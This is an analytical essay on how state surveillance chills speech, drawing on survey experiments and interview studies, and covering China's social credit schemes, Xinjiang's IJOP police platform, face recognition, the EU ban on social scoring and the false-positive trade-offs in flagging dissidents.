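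In the story, the university orders students out of a new residence hall and into an old, badly maintained one without lowering the rent. The students consider complaining through the Ministry of Education's online mailbox. They are more likely to succeed if more of them complain, but the university may interrogate those it identifies or record a demerit against them. Xu then gave each participant one of three endings. In one, the university has secretly promised benefits to some residents in return for the names of those who complain. In another, it identifies them by monitoring online activity through its internet servers. In the control version, it does not know who complained.

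Most students answered the same questions before and after reading the ending, and Xu compared how much their answers changed.

| | Average answer | Informers | Server monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in students in the same hall (0–10) | 6.1 | −1.4 | −0.6 |
| Approval of the university (0–10) | 5.2 | −1.4 | −0.3, not significant |
| Own intention to complain (1–4) | 2.3 | −0.1, not significant | −0.3 |
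| Guess at the share of the hall that would complain | 44% | −18 points | −16 points |

Xu concludes that both kinds of surveillance deter participation, but digital surveillance does less damage to trust and the authority's legitimacy, so governments can expand it with less resistance. The evidence of deterrence is stronger for server monitoring than for informers. The informers' effect on students' own intentions was not significant in the main analysis, but was significant in a second analysis designed for ranked answers. Since the complaint was online, students may have thought they could hide it from their neighbours.

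The comparison of trust has limited value. Students read that some of their neighbours were secretly informing on them for a reward, then rated how far they trusted those neighbours, so a fall in trust was to be expected. They may also have disapproved of the university for bribing people rather than for using human informers as such. Real informer systems often depend on rewards and betrayal, so the scenario is realistic, but it does not isolate the effect of replacing a person with a machine.

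The large fall in expected participation suggests that surveillance can lower V, the value of speaking, as well as raise p, because a complaint from a few students is less likely to succeed. If a student thinks complaining is worthwhile only when 40% of the hall joins in, and their estimate of how many will join falls from 44% to 28%, they will stay quiet even if they have no fear for themselves. Other students may reason the same way, so the belief that others are afraid can itself keep students quiet, and their silence then seems to confirm the belief.

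Xu's further analysis suggests that server monitoring reduced students' intention to complain mainly by changing these guesses, not by reducing trust. This conclusion depends on the assumption that nothing else links a student's guess to their intention. But students who have already decided not to complain may well assume that others will do the same, in which case the decision causes the guess.

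### Not knowing who informs

Students could send a complaint to a ministry's mailbox without meeting or trusting anyone, but planning a demonstration requires both. *‘I started seeing shadows everywhere’* (Stevens, Fussey and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 12 people in Zimbabwe, of whom 11 were activists, opposition politicians, journalists and others whom the state had targeted, and one was a state security agent. *The Chilling Effects of Surveillance and Human Rights* (Murray, Fussey and colleagues, 2023) draws on 12 interviews in Zimbabwe and 32 in Uganda. The two articles share many Zimbabwean quotations, so they are not independent evidence about that country.

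The interviewees believed that the authorities read their posts, had people inside their WhatsApp groups, and had recruited some of their friends and colleagues. Some were not sure they could trust even their relatives. One Ugandan said people saw phones as compromised and so could not use them to organise.

Much of this had a basis in fact. Zimbabwean police had arrested people over messages in private WhatsApp groups, including a man they accused of circulating a message that called the president inept. When one interviewee went to a police station to give notice of a meeting, officers questioned her about her social media posts instead. A 2007 law lets the state intercept communications and requires telecommunications companies to help. Stevens and colleagues also cite press reports that the Chinese company Huawei had helped several governments, including Zimbabwe's, access their opponents'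 private communications.

Many of the documented methods needed little technology. Labour is cheap in Zimbabwe, so paying an informer can cost less than technical surveillance. Encryption prevents outsiders from reading a message in transit, but it doesn't stop a group member from taking a screenshot. An informer who knows the group can also collect a message, identify its writer and understand its meaning all at once, which covers three of the four steps of monitoring. Informers are effective wherever the state has them, but nobody outside the security services knows where they are.

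Zimbabwean officials encouraged people to think that surveillance was everywhere. In 2007 the state secretly filmed Pius Ncube, a Catholic archbishop who criticised the government, in his bedroom, and the footage appeared on prime-time news. He resigned and stopped commenting publicly on politics. A state security minister later warned critics that "we will visit your bedrooms", and an information minister said that a "cyber-team" was constantly watching social media. The Ncube case made such threats believable, although few people could check how many bedrooms or accounts the state was watching.

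Uncertainty about informers damaged friendships. One activist had a relationship with a man who used a false name and would not show her his identity documents. Before a demonstration he asked whether she was going, and she said she would be busy at home. She went anyway and saw him there. Afterwards she felt constantly watched and would leave friends at a bar without saying goodbye. Three or four colleagues had told another interviewee that someone had offered them money for information. The interviewee no longer left a cup of coffee in the office kitchen, for fear that somebody would poison it.

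It also limited how many people could organise together. Interviewees described working only in small, trusted circles and giving up on large demonstrations. One possible reason is that the chance of including an informer rises with the size of the group. Suppose an activist thinks that any one person has a 3% chance of being an informer, independently of the others. In a group with four other people, the chance of at least one informer is 1 − 0.97⁴, or about 11%. With 99 other people, it is 1 − 0.97⁹⁹, or about 95%. The activist could therefore trust each person enough to stay friends and still consider a mass movement too risky. This may be why trust mattered so much to these activists but seemed to matter little to Xu's students.

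People who kept speaking often changed how they spoke. A Ugandan who appeared on television began to talk "in parables" after nervous station owners asked for a milder tone. Another Ugandan said they wondered before each post whether it was worth going back to prison for, which is very close to the decision rule. Some worried more about what the authorities might do to their friends and family than about themselves. In Zimbabwe, one well-known activist said that about a third of their tweets passed on information from people who were afraid to post it themselves.

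The effect of surveillance here is hard to separate from that of violence. Interviewees spoke of abduction, torture and forced disappearance, so C was very large, and believing there was even a small chance of being caught would silence many people. Murray and colleagues nevertheless think similar effects are likely in all contexts, though to differing degrees. They point to research on British protests against fracking, in which local people said that police filming had deterred supporters and landowners stopped letting protesters camp after the police contacted them. The British example helps their case, but the similarity between Uganda and Zimbabwe supports it less than it seems to, because in both countries the researchers chose people who challenged the government and who had experienced surveillance or strongly suspected it. Similar answers are therefore not surprising.

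### From the study to ordinary life

People lose almost nothing by declining to answer a survey question, so a slight worry can be enough to stop them answering, as with idle reading on Wikipedia. A person who wants to report a corrupt official or find a missing relative has a much stronger reason to speak, and Karpa's 3.3-point effect is weak evidence of whether a reminder would stop them. The same caution applies to the Swiss ratings of comfort and to the Chinese students' intentions in an imaginary dispute. The Swiss participants also had to paste a link or answer a personal question, which is closer to real behaviour, but they were disclosing this to a university they trusted. In follow-up discussions with 33 of them, those who noticed a difference from everyday life said they held back more outside the study.

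People outside a study seldom read a warning about surveillance just before they give an opinion. An experiment that uses such a warning may therefore overstate how often people think about surveillance, even if it understates how much they fear it when they do.

The experiments also measure only the extra effect of a reminder on people who already live with surveillance. Nearly a third of Karpa's control group declined to answer each political question without any reminder. Some had no opinion and others were afraid, but the survey cannot show how many were in each group. Total self-censorship could be far larger than 3.3 points. Questionnaires also miss altered speech, because someone who answers in parables is still counted as having answered.

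None of the experiments shows whether the effect lasts. Festic and colleagues compared people who had seen more articles on data collection with those who had seen fewer, and found a difference only in comfort with searching. They infer that chilling effects are mostly immediate reactions to a situation. But everyone had the same 70% chance of seeing such an article at each prompt, so most people saw between 11 and 15, which is too narrow a range to show much about whether the effect builds up. Comfort with sharing opinions rose by about 0.23 points over the six weeks, perhaps because participants got used to the questions. That rise was larger than the drop caused by a single article.

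Fear may also have kept people out of the studies. Several people whom Stevens and colleagues approached declined or did not reply, and surveillance had made activists suspicious of strangers who asked questions. Those who talked were still politically active, so the interviews probably missed people whom surveillance had silenced completely, and they also missed people whom it had never troubled.

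Xu looked for evidence outside the experiment in the explosions at the port of Tianjin on 12 August 2015, which killed 173 people. Censorship on the social media site Weibo rose about tenfold afterwards, while a national survey was already under way. Xu compared internet users interviewed in the two weeks before the explosions with those interviewed in the two weeks after. Agreement that the law protects the right to criticise the government publicly fell by about 0.7 points on a five-point scale, as did agreement that petitions go unobstructed. Trust in other people did not change significantly, which is consistent with the idea that digital control does little to reduce it.

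These results are fragile. The fall in confidence about free speech does not appear when the comparison covers only one week before and one week after, and the fall for petitions disappears in some of Xu's alternative models. Censorship had increased, so respondents may have been accurately reporting what they saw rather than expressing fear. The survey also recorded only what they thought of the law, not whether they posted or petitioned less.

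## China's social credit system

People outside China often describe its social credit system as an AI that watches every citizen and turns everything they do into one score. *A review of modern surveillance techniques and their presence in our society* (2022) describes software that spots jaywalkers on camera and automatically takes points off their scores, which govern access to healthcare, education and travel. In September 2026, *Китай, де за вами стежать навіть сміттєві баки* (Nesterenko, 2026), an article on a Ukrainian television channel's website, still presented the story as fact and added that a careless online comment could lose someone points. If this were true, people would almost certainly be punished for a critical remark, and they would expect to be.

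China has no social credit score. *China's social credit score*, an article by Brussee for the German research institute MERICS, describes the real system as fragmented, barely digitised and mainly concerned with businesses.

### The parts of the system

In Chinese law, "social credit" means roughly how well people and organisations fulfil their legal duties and contracts. Chaoyang Municipal People's Congress' *朝阳市社会信用条例* (2026), a city regulation passed in June, defines it this way. Several separate schemes share the name.

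| Scheme | Who is judged | Who judges | What may follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklists | People and firms that commit specific offences | Courts and regulators | Public naming, limits on travel, spending and jobs |
| Company ratings | Businesses | Regulators | More or fewer inspections |
| Financial credit reports | Borrowers | Lenders, using a government-run database | Easier or harder borrowing |
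| City schemes | Residents of some cities | Local officials | Discounts and, in some places, penalties |
| Private scores such as Sesame Credit | Customers | Technology companies | Waived deposits, better loan terms |

The blacklists have the most serious consequences for individuals. In 2013 the Supreme People's Court began publishing the names and partly hidden identity numbers of people who refuse to comply with court rulings, according to *Courts crack down on noncompliance with rulings* (Cao, 2026). The official criteria, reproduced in Yinchuan Municipal Government's *严重失信主体名单汇总*, cover people who can meet an obligation but refuse to, or who hide their assets. Other national lists cover draft evaders and employers who withhold migrant workers' wages.

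Good Authority, a political science site, notes that blacklisted people reportedly could not buy plane tickets. SCCEI's *Information Control and Public Support for China's Social Credit System*, a brief from a Stanford University research centre, adds that penalties can restrict access to trains, hotels, good schools and government jobs. The travel bans in the popular story are real, but a debtor is barred from flying because of a court's finding, not a score.

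National rules limit what agencies may record and how they may punish. The National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, publishes a catalogue of permitted data and a list of permitted penalties. The catalogue, *全国公共信用信息基础目录（2025年版）* (2025), allowed 13 kinds of information, including court judgments and business registrations. The list, *全国失信惩戒措施基础清单（2025年版）* (2025), allowed 14 penalties, including limits on spending, leaving the country and continuing one's education. Agencies may go further only where a law or a central policy document permits it, though local legislation can add penalties. New editions with the same totals replaced both in April 2026 and are valid for two years, according to GMT8 Press' *Further clarify the scope of public credit information inclusion* (2026).

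Since 1 April 2026, new rules have governed how people and companies can clear their records after correcting a fault, according to the law firm CMS. The government published a draft national social credit law in November 2022, but in January 2026 NPC Observer's *Social Credit System Development Law* still listed it as not enacted.

Much of the recent rule-making concerns business. In March 2026 the State Council, China's cabinet, released the *Implementation Plan for Establishing a Comprehensive Evaluation System for Enterprise Credit Status* (2026). Caixin's *China to Blacklist Severe Financial Violators for Three Years* (2026) reports that the financial regulator announced a three-year blacklist for severe violators in July, to take effect in October. Officials use company scores mainly to decide whom to inspect, and the scores can be uninformative. Brussee notes that the e-commerce company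 Alibaba had the highest possible score in Zhejiang province despite its monopolistic behaviour. The state also scores cities. Under the indicators in Huanan County Government's *《城市信用监测预警指标（2026年版）》责任分工* (2026), a city earns one point for each of five national policy documents that it reposts online.

### City scores and the use of AI

Some local governments tried to score residents. According to Brussee, the city of Suining reportedly deducted points for petitions to the government and online comments, and Rongcheng did so for littering or jaywalking. Official media criticised many of these pilots, and in 2019 the central authorities said that scores could not be used to penalise citizens. Rongcheng revised its scheme in 2021 so that residents had to apply to join and could receive only rewards. Brussee compares the surviving schemes to airline loyalty programmes and says that few people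 use them.

Some people in China have had a social credit score. SCCEI's *Assessing China’s “National Model” Social Credit System* summarises a study by the sociologists Chuncheng Liu and Akos Rona-Tas, who did fieldwork from 2019 to 2022 in a city of about a million people that they call "Meritown". Every adult there had a score that started at 1,000 points, and 389 rules raised or lowered it. Residents at the top level got discounts on heating, and those at the bottom faced police monitoring. Only 19 of about 330 cities had local systems of this type.

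Even Meritown relied heavily on people. Its data came from agencies such as the traffic police and from neighbourhood committee staff, who reported everyday behaviour such as how residents disposed of rubbish. According to SCCEI, most local schemes share records between agencies rather than watch people in real time, and they make limited use of advanced algorithms. *Global AI Ethics* (2019) likewise reported that the data the system evaluated did not include AI or face recognition. Private companies do use algorithms to predict who is creditworthy. *AI could turn China's social rating system into surveillance tool, scholar warns* (IANS, November 2026) reported a Chinese legal scholar's warning about the government integrating AI into the system, which suggests that such integration is still largely a future risk.

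Social credit is strongest at two of the four steps of monitoring, identifying people and acting on what is found. Identification is strong because official records carry identity numbers. The system involves little interpretation, since a court or regulator has usually already decided that someone broke a rule. China's cameras and police databases, which are used to interpret behaviour, are separate systems.

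### How the single-score story arose

In 2014 the State Council published a plan to build a national social credit system by 2020. The original plan did not include an all-encompassing score, according to MERICS's *China's Social Credit System in 2021*. Readers could easily think it did, because the plan aimed to promote trustworthiness throughout society. Brussee dates the State Council's first formal mention of personal scores to late 2016, when it said it would explore the idea.

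Alibaba's Sesame Credit scored its users and rewarded those with high scores. It had only an indirect connection to the government's plans, and the central bank eventually denied the company a credit licence. But Sesame's scores, the courts' travel bans and the points used in a few pilot cities together make up nearly all of the popular story about social credit. Translation added to the confusion because, as Brookings' *China's Orwellian social credit score isn't real* points out, English texts often render the Chinese term for credit reporting as "credit scoring".

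Researchers also contributed to the misunderstanding. *Central Planning, Local Experiments*, an early MERICS report by Ohlberg, Lang and Ahmed, said that the system was designed to "monitor and rate citizens and companies". This was a defensible summary while cities were testing scores, but readers could easily take it to mean a single national rating. Headlines then compared China to "Nosedive", an episode of the television series *Black Mirror* in which people's ratings determine their place in society. Brussee quotes similar claims from European parliamentary debates and online commentary, including one that a score of 950 would lead to re-education.

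The story about China's social credit system began with real plans and pilots, but many people who repeated it did not update it when the pilots failed or changed.

### What people in China know and think

*China's Social Credit Systems and Public Opinion* (Kostka, 2019) surveyed 2,209 internet users aged 14 to 65 from February to April 2018. It found that 80% approved of social credit systems, 19% were neutral and 1% disapproved. Wealthier, better-educated and urban people approved most, perhaps because they had the most access to benefits such as deposit-free rentals.

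Respondents knew much more about the commercial systems than the government ones. Over 80% used a commercial system, usually Sesame Credit, according to MERICS's *China's social credit systems are highly popular*. Although 43% lived in a place with a government pilot, only 11% of those people knew they were part of one. Those who knew made up less than 5% of the whole sample, but 7% of the sample said they were in a local pilot, so perhaps a third of that 7% lived somewhere without one.

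High approval in an authoritarian country may partly reflect caution. Half of the respondents approved strongly, which MERICS takes as a sign of real support, but a frightened person can choose "strongly approve" as easily as "somewhat approve". If most respondents were thinking of Sesame Credit, their approval is also weak evidence of support for the government's own schemes.

People may also approve because they have heard little about repression. Xu, Kostka and Cao (2022), in *Information Control and Public Support for Social Credit Systems in China*, tested this with 750 students at three elite universities in 2019. They randomly divided the students into four groups. One read about the system punishing a drunk driver who had caused an accident, another read about it punishing a citizen who had criticised the government, a third read about both, and the control group read about neither.

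Learning about the repressive use lowered support by 12%, which would take the average from 7.5 out of 10 to about 6.6. Reading about the drunk driver did not raise support. Support fell more among students who got their information only from state media, where they were unlikely to have learned of the repressive use. The researchers analysed 646 state media reports and found that 2.8% were negative in any way and only one contained a sentence on possible political repression.

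Support remained fairly high even among the students who had read about the punished critic. However, the text also reminded them that the state punishes criticism, and Karpa's reminder of surveillance made people in Kazakhstan less willing to answer political questions. Some of the Chinese students may have hidden their disapproval for the same reason, in which case support actually fell by more than 12%.

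### Whether the system silences people

These results measure approval, which is a poor guide to whether people silence themselves. A person may welcome a system that punishes fraud and still avoid signing a petition because of that system.

Local rules are the clearest evidence that social credit could chill lawful activity. Meritown had 71 "severe" offences that immediately lowered a resident's level. A quarter of them were political, and two-thirds of those, or about 12, involved petitioning the local government, which is legal. SCCEI also reports that at least 10 local governments had rules for punishing petitioners or protesters. These rules show that officials could punish political activity, but not how often they did so or how many people gave up a petition as a result.

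In 2018, most residents of pilot areas did not know that the social credit score existed, so it could not deter them. Meritown's residents probably had more reason to pay attention to their scores, which could affect their heating bills.

The court blacklist mainly affects speech when speech leads to a lawsuit. Suppose a blogger loses a defamation case and refuses to publish the apology that the court orders. The court could then blacklist the blogger for refusing to comply, which would bring a travel ban. This raises C, the cost of punishment, in the decision rule. The NDRC's requirement that penalties have a legal basis offers little protection, because Chinese law restricts speech.

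Blacklisting may also isolate critics without frightening anyone. In an experiment that was not about social credit, Pan, Xu and Xu found that when a government charges a dissident with a non-political crime, people think less of the dissident's morals and are less willing to protest for them. An official record of "dishonesty" could discredit a petitioner in the same way. Xu, Kostka and Cao analysed a national online survey of 2,028 people, in which 62% said they would look differently at a friend with a low score or hesitate to think well of them.

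The single-score story probably has little effect on speech inside China, because the people who believe it mostly live abroad, where the system cannot punish them. The Spectator's *Chinese Whispers* says Chinese internet users mocked Western reports with the joke "-278 points: Immediate execution". FES's *Closing Regulatory Loopholes or Imposing Total Control?* reports that most of Kostka's respondents were convinced that the intelligence services could already see their data. That belief may well make people careful about what they say, but they would hold it even if social credit did not exist.

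### The European ban on social scoring

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has banned "social scoring" since February 2025. The ban covers AI systems that evaluate or classify people over a period of time based on their social behaviour or personal characteristics. It applies only if the resulting score leads to harmful treatment that is either unrelated to the setting the data came from, or unjustified or disproportionate to the behaviour. A city would break the law if it used AI to score tenants' social lives and then cut their benefits based on the score. Banks can generally still use AI to judge whether a customer will repay a loan, although the Act regulates such credit scoring as high-risk.

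The ban that the European Commission originally proposed applied only to public authorities. The EU's member states and the European Parliament extended it to private companies, so it could also cover a commercial score used against people in unrelated areas of life.

The Act does not mention China, so China's influence on it can only be inferred. The ban on punishing people in unrelated settings closely matches the popular story about social credit, which European politicians had repeated. But Brussee thinks that interest in social credit often came from wider anxieties about digital technology, and those anxieties could have produced a similar ban without China. The story probably made the ban easier to agree on.

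The ban would leave much of the real Chinese system untouched. Courts can blacklist debtors without AI, and the Act's definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written entirely by people, which probably covers Meritown's points system. Brussee notes that China has also pledged to ban the use of AI for social scoring, but it could keep that pledge without abolishing its blacklists.

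## China's cameras and police data platforms

China's police surveillance systems are separate from social credit and much more powerful. Skynet is the general name for the camera networks in Chinese cities, and Sharp Eyes, which began around 2016, is the rural equivalent. Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) cites a count of 176 million surveillance cameras in China's public and private spaces in 2016, and a forecast of 626 million by 2020. In the far-western region of Xinjiang, police also use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), which combines data about residents and sends officials to investigate some of them. By 2019 the government was holding up to a million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims there in "political education" camps.

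Much of what outsiders know about the IJOP comes from the app that officials use to communicate with it. Human Rights Watch obtained a copy in early 2018, and Cure53, a security company in Berlin, reverse-engineered it. They could see what information officials had to collect and check, but they had no password and could not reach the central system, so they could not see what its software did with that information.

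### How the systems work, step by step

The IJOP is strongest at collecting data. It gets information from cameras, checkpoints and devices that record the identifying addresses of nearby phones and computers. It also uses records of parcel deliveries and electricity use. Officials add what they learn on home visits, including a person's height, blood type and political affiliation. In a separate programme, the authorities took DNA samples, fingerprints and iris scans from residents aged 12 to 65.

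Police elsewhere in China can also obtain a great deal of data, though not all of it easily. *When Does Surveillance Trigger Resistance?* (Chen and Zhan, 2025) describes interviews with police officers in a southern city between August and October 2022. City authorities could approve access to phone locations, call records and text messages, but officers needed permission from a provincial command centre to see data from WeChat, China's main messaging app. The officers preferred location data because it was convenient and accurate.

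Identification often requires no AI. People in China must give their national identity number to use many services, so a phone or a train ticket is already linked to a name. Human Rights Watch found that the IJOP app uses face recognition to check whether a face matches the photograph on an identity card, or whether two documents show the same person. This is much easier than finding an unknown face among millions, because the software makes only one comparison and so has only one chance of a false match.

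Police have also bought systems for the harder task. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2018 contract in which a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a face recognition system to cover at least 30 million people. The contract is good evidence of what the police wanted, but not of how well the system worked.

The interpretation of the data was much cruder. Most of the rules Human Rights Watch could see were simple if-then statements, such as "if the driver is not the car's registered owner, investigate the driver". The app listed 36 types of people for special attention, including those who had stopped using a smartphone, used an abnormal amount of electricity, knew how to weld and make explosives, or seldom used their front door and did not socialise with neighbours. Officials also had to record whether a person used any of 51 internet tools, including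 WhatsApp and Skype. Software can apply such rules correctly and still give police almost no information about whether somebody is dangerous.

Officials then had to act on what the system flagged. The app sent them "investigative missions", which required them to visit people, question them and their relatives, and fill in a form. From 2014 the Xinjiang authorities sent 200,000 officials to visit and monitor residents. One official complained that colleagues had worked so hard to keep up with the IJOP that their eyes were "tired and reddened". The app scored officials on how well they completed their tasks, and those who fell short risked detention themselves, especially if they belonged to an ethnic minority.

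People therefore collected much of the data and did most of the checking. The platform's records also had gaps. When someone's phone or identity card stopped appearing in the data, an official investigated and could choose "has left Xinjiang" from a menu. Human Rights Watch infers that the IJOP was probably not connected to similar systems in other regions, since a connected system would already have shown that the person had left.

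This version of the app dates from November 2017, and police have had years to automate more of the work. Language models can now read and sort text in ways that the 2017 rules could not. Beraja and colleagues found that police departments hired fewer officers in the year after they bought face recognition, and that a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks rather than on patrol. In Truex's *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, the political scientist Molly Roberts says automation could also free governments from depending on human watchers, who may have goals of their own.

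### Displays of power

In April 2018, police in Nanchang arrested a man at a pop concert attended by about 60,000 people. They wanted him for an alleged financial crime and said cameras at the entrance had recognised him. News outlets around the world repeated the story, which could leave readers thinking that Chinese police can find anyone in any crowd.

But the police already knew whom they were looking for, and he had walked through a gate with a camera. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) argues that AI can confirm a person's identity when the state already has a suspect, but is far less reliable at picking out "risky" people from millions of ordinary citizens. The concert is an example of the first task, but people who hear about it may assume the police are equally good at the second.

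A single arrest also doesn't show how often the software makes mistakes. The arrest could have made the news even if the software had wrongly matched one visitor in 1,000 to a wanted person, which would have meant about 60 false alarms that evening. It could also have made the news if five other fugitives had walked past the cameras undetected, since the police would not have known about them.

Officials put on similar displays for each other. In early 2018 a village party secretary in Xinjiang demonstrated the IJOP to a superior, according to a local government report quoted by Human Rights Watch. The secretary picked a household at random, and a technician immediately brought up its coordinates and information about the family. The secretary then chose a vehicle number, and the operator located the vehicle. The demonstration was impressive evidence of data collection and identification,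 but it did not involve judging whether the family had done anything wrong. Anastasopoulos and Lian add that local officials have reasons to report what their superiors want to hear, and that companies overstate the reliability of their products. Senior leaders may therefore overestimate their own surveillance as much as the public does.

Chinese citizens object to some kinds of monitoring more than others. In March and April 2023, Chen and Zhan surveyed 2,133 internet users, most of them under 40, and asked them to rate four measures from 1 (strongly oppose) to 4 (strongly support).

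| Measure | Average support |
|---|---|
| Cameras in public areas | 3.35 |
| Cameras in residential areas | 3.30 |
| Tracking phone locations | 2.7 |
| Analysing phone use, including WeChat conversations, searches and purchases | 2.2 |

All respondents first read that surveillance helps to catch criminals and control pandemics. Some also read that the state can use it to analyse citizens' daily activities, that the state had used it to suppress dissent, or both. Reading both lowered support for location tracking by 0.27 points and for public cameras by 0.12. The choice of technology mattered more, with support about 0.6 points lower for location tracking than for residential cameras.

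Survey respondents disliked the reading of their messages most, but police in the southern city used phone locations more readily than WeChat data, which required higher-level approval. People may therefore worry more about what they write than about where they carry their phones, even when their location is more likely to lead to a police visit. However, the interviews covered only one city, and the survey asked what people supported, not what they thought the police could do.

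Many respondents were willing to oppose state surveillance in the survey, and its anonymity may have helped. However, only about half of those who started the questionnaire finished it, and the more fearful may have been among those who stopped. The survey also can't show whether official boasts frighten people, because every group read that criminals find it difficult to evade "Sky Net".

### The calibration dilemma

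A government that wants to find opponents it does not yet know must decide how suspicious a person has to look before its surveillance system flags them. Lowering this threshold catches more real opponents but also flags more harmless people. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this trade-off "the autocrat's calibration dilemma" and argue that better software cannot remove it.

The problem is severe because organisers of protests are rare. Suppose a region has 10 million people, of whom 1,000 are real organisers. A system flags 99% of the organisers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else:

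- correct flags: 1,000 × 0.99 = 990
- false flags: 9,999,000 × 0.01 = 99,990

The system correctly classifies 99% of people in each group, yet only 990 of its 100,980 flags are correct, or about one in 102. If each official can check one flag a day, a team of 500 would need more than six months to check them all.

The government can raise the threshold, at a price. The lower two rows of this table use invented but plausible error rates.

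| Threshold | Organisers flagged | Organisers missed | Harmless people flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (99% and 1%) | 990 | 10 | 99,990 | 1% |
| Medium (70% and 0.05%) | 700 | 300 | about 5,000 | 12% |
| High (30% and 0.001%) | 300 | 700 | about 100 | 75% |

At the high threshold, the same 500 officials could check every flag in a day, but 700 organisers would remain free to plan a protest. Better software would improve the results at every threshold, but the government would still have to choose between checking more flags and missing more organisers.

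Anastasopoulos and Lian give two further reasons why the problem persists. People who know what the system looks for will evade detection by using coded language or leaving their phones at home, so a model trained on past behaviour becomes less accurate. The data are also unreliable, because local officials may hide trouble or exaggerate threats, depending on whether their superiors want stability or vigilance.

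A system can still be very useful to the police when 99% of its flags are wrong. One in 10,000 people searched is an organiser, compared with about one in 102 of those flagged, so organisers are almost 100 times as common on the police's list. If the police could apply a second test with the same error rates, and its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first, 980 organisers and about 1,000 harmless people would remain, and nearly half the flags would be correct. In practice, officials would often recheck the same data and repeat some of the same mistakes.

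The system can be very dangerous for organisers even if it is wasteful for the police. At the low threshold, it flags 99% of organisers and only 1% of other people, so organising raises a person's chance of being flagged by 98 percentage points.

Moving from the medium to the low threshold catches 290 more organisers and flags about 95,000 more harmless people, or roughly 330 for each extra organiser. A government will choose the low threshold if it thinks missing one organiser is worse than wrongly investigating 330 people. In a country with independent courts and a free press, 330 wrongful investigations can lead to lawsuits, compensation and lost elections. A government that faces none of these may have little reason to avoid wrongful investigations.

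Xinjiang seems to have been such a case. Official documents stated that people "who ought to be taken, should be taken". In 2019 the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published leaked police bulletins. According to one, the IJOP flagged 24,412 "suspicious" people in southern Xinjiang during one week in June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", meaning the camps, and criminally detained another 706, together about two-thirds of those flagged. It is hard to believe that anyone carefully checked so many cases so quickly.

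The authorities had also widened the definition of a threat. If a government treats using WhatsApp or leaving by the back door as a sign of disloyalty, most of the people it flags have done what it objects to. Anyone looking for terrorists would consider them false positives, but the government might not.

Anastasopoulos and Lian expect false positives to produce grievances and eventually a backlash. Their main Chinese example is the health code, a phone app that rated people green, yellow or red during the COVID-19 pandemic and could stop them from travelling or even leaving home. Many people received a red code without a clear explanation or a workable way to appeal. In 2022, officials in Henan province reportedly turned bank depositors' codes red to stop them travelling to a protest over their frozen savings. This was deliberate abuse, so it is weak evidence about statistical error. Backlash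 may depend more on who suffers from errors than on how many there are. The health code affected nearly everyone in China, while the mass detentions in Xinjiang fell mainly on minorities whom the rest of the population rarely met.

### More arrests and slower growth in welfare

In *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, the political scientist Xu Xu, who ran the survey experiment on students' complaints described earlier, studies what Chinese governments do once they can identify their opponents. Xu argues that because frightened citizens hide their views, a ruler cannot tell committed opponents from mildly dissatisfied people and has to keep the whole population content, for example through welfare. Once surveillance reveals the committed opponents, the ruler can arrest them and has less need to spend on everyone else.

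Xu tested this with the Golden Shield Project, a national police programme that began around 2000. Its first phase linked population databases to identity checks at hotels, internet cafés and stations. If a blacklisted petitioner booked a ticket to Beijing, the system alerted the local police, who sent officers to stop the trip. About 40 prefectures, administrative areas that each contain several counties, finished this phase by 2005, while about 280 finished later. Xu compared how spending changed in the two groups. If it had risen by 30% in the early group and 20% in the late one, Xu would attribute the extra 10 points to surveillance, assuming that spending would otherwise have risen equally in both.

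Counties with the completed system later spent about 12% more on police, prosecutors and courts than the comparison predicted. Two other methods gave estimates of 4% and 7%. In a joint analysis of county budgets, security spending was about 29 million yuan higher per county, while welfare spending was 31 million lower and agricultural spending 10 million lower. Both still grew, but more slowly than in other counties. Education spending did not change significantly.

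The second phase added street cameras in 660 pilot counties, in three waves completed between 2008 and 2012. Xu counted political detentions from 2006 to 2017 in a database kept by a US congressional commission. On average, each pilot county detained about 0.1 more political prisoners a year than the comparison predicted, an increase equal to more than two-thirds of the 0.13 average for all counties. Across all 660, that comes to about 63 additional prisoners a year. The database surely misses many cases, but the small number fits Xu's idea that better information lets a government repress a few carefully chosen people.

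The evidence on detentions is more convincing than the evidence on spending. Before the third and largest wave of cameras, detention trends were almost the same in pilot and other counties, and the result holds without Beijing, Tibet and Xinjiang. The spending data cover only two years after the first phase. The national police ministry had also given the 40 early prefectures awards for their work on the project. Their police may have been unusually ambitious or well connected, and so could have received larger budgets anyway.

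Xu also found that the number of hospital beds grew 2.4% less and grain production 4.7% less in counties with the new cameras. Street cameras seem unlikely to reduce harvests within a few years. Pilot counties may have been losing farmland to growing cities, although Xu adjusted for the size of local farming and industry.

By 2017 the number of political prisoners in pilot counties had fallen back to the level in other counties. Xu suggests that the police may already have arrested most dissidents, or that people had learned to hide. In the first case, the police's actual ability to surveil dissidents would have silenced them. If people had instead learned to hide, they may have gone quiet out of fear or kept talking where the police could not hear them, and the data cannot show which.

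### Face recognition and later unrest

The systems Xu studied were mostly built before face recognition became common. Beraja and colleagues studied the newer technology by matching 9,267 reports of local unrest between 2014 and 2020 with almost three million government contracts. In 28,023 of these contracts, police and other security bodies bought from companies that make face recognition software.

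When unrest in a Chinese prefecture rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a figure typically varies), its security agencies bought 0.2 standard deviations more face recognition in the next quarter. They also bought more high-resolution cameras. Purchases were only slightly higher just before the unrest, so the police seem to have been reacting to it.

It was harder to tell whether the technology then reduced unrest, because places with the most unrest also bought the most technology, so a simple comparison could make face recognition look as if it caused protests. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, which can make it easier or harder for people to gather. They estimated which local weather conditions tended to accompany unrest when there was also unrest elsewhere in China, then tested whether those conditions led to less unrest where the police had already bought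 more face recognition.

In a prefecture with average past purchases, a rise of one standard deviation in favourable weather increased unrest by about 0.92 standard deviations. Where past purchases were one standard deviation above average, the increase was about 0.69, a quarter smaller. The increase was at least halved where the police had bought both face recognition and cameras. Face recognition bought by institutions such as schools and hospitals made no clear difference, which suggests the result did not simply come from richer or better-run places buying more technology.

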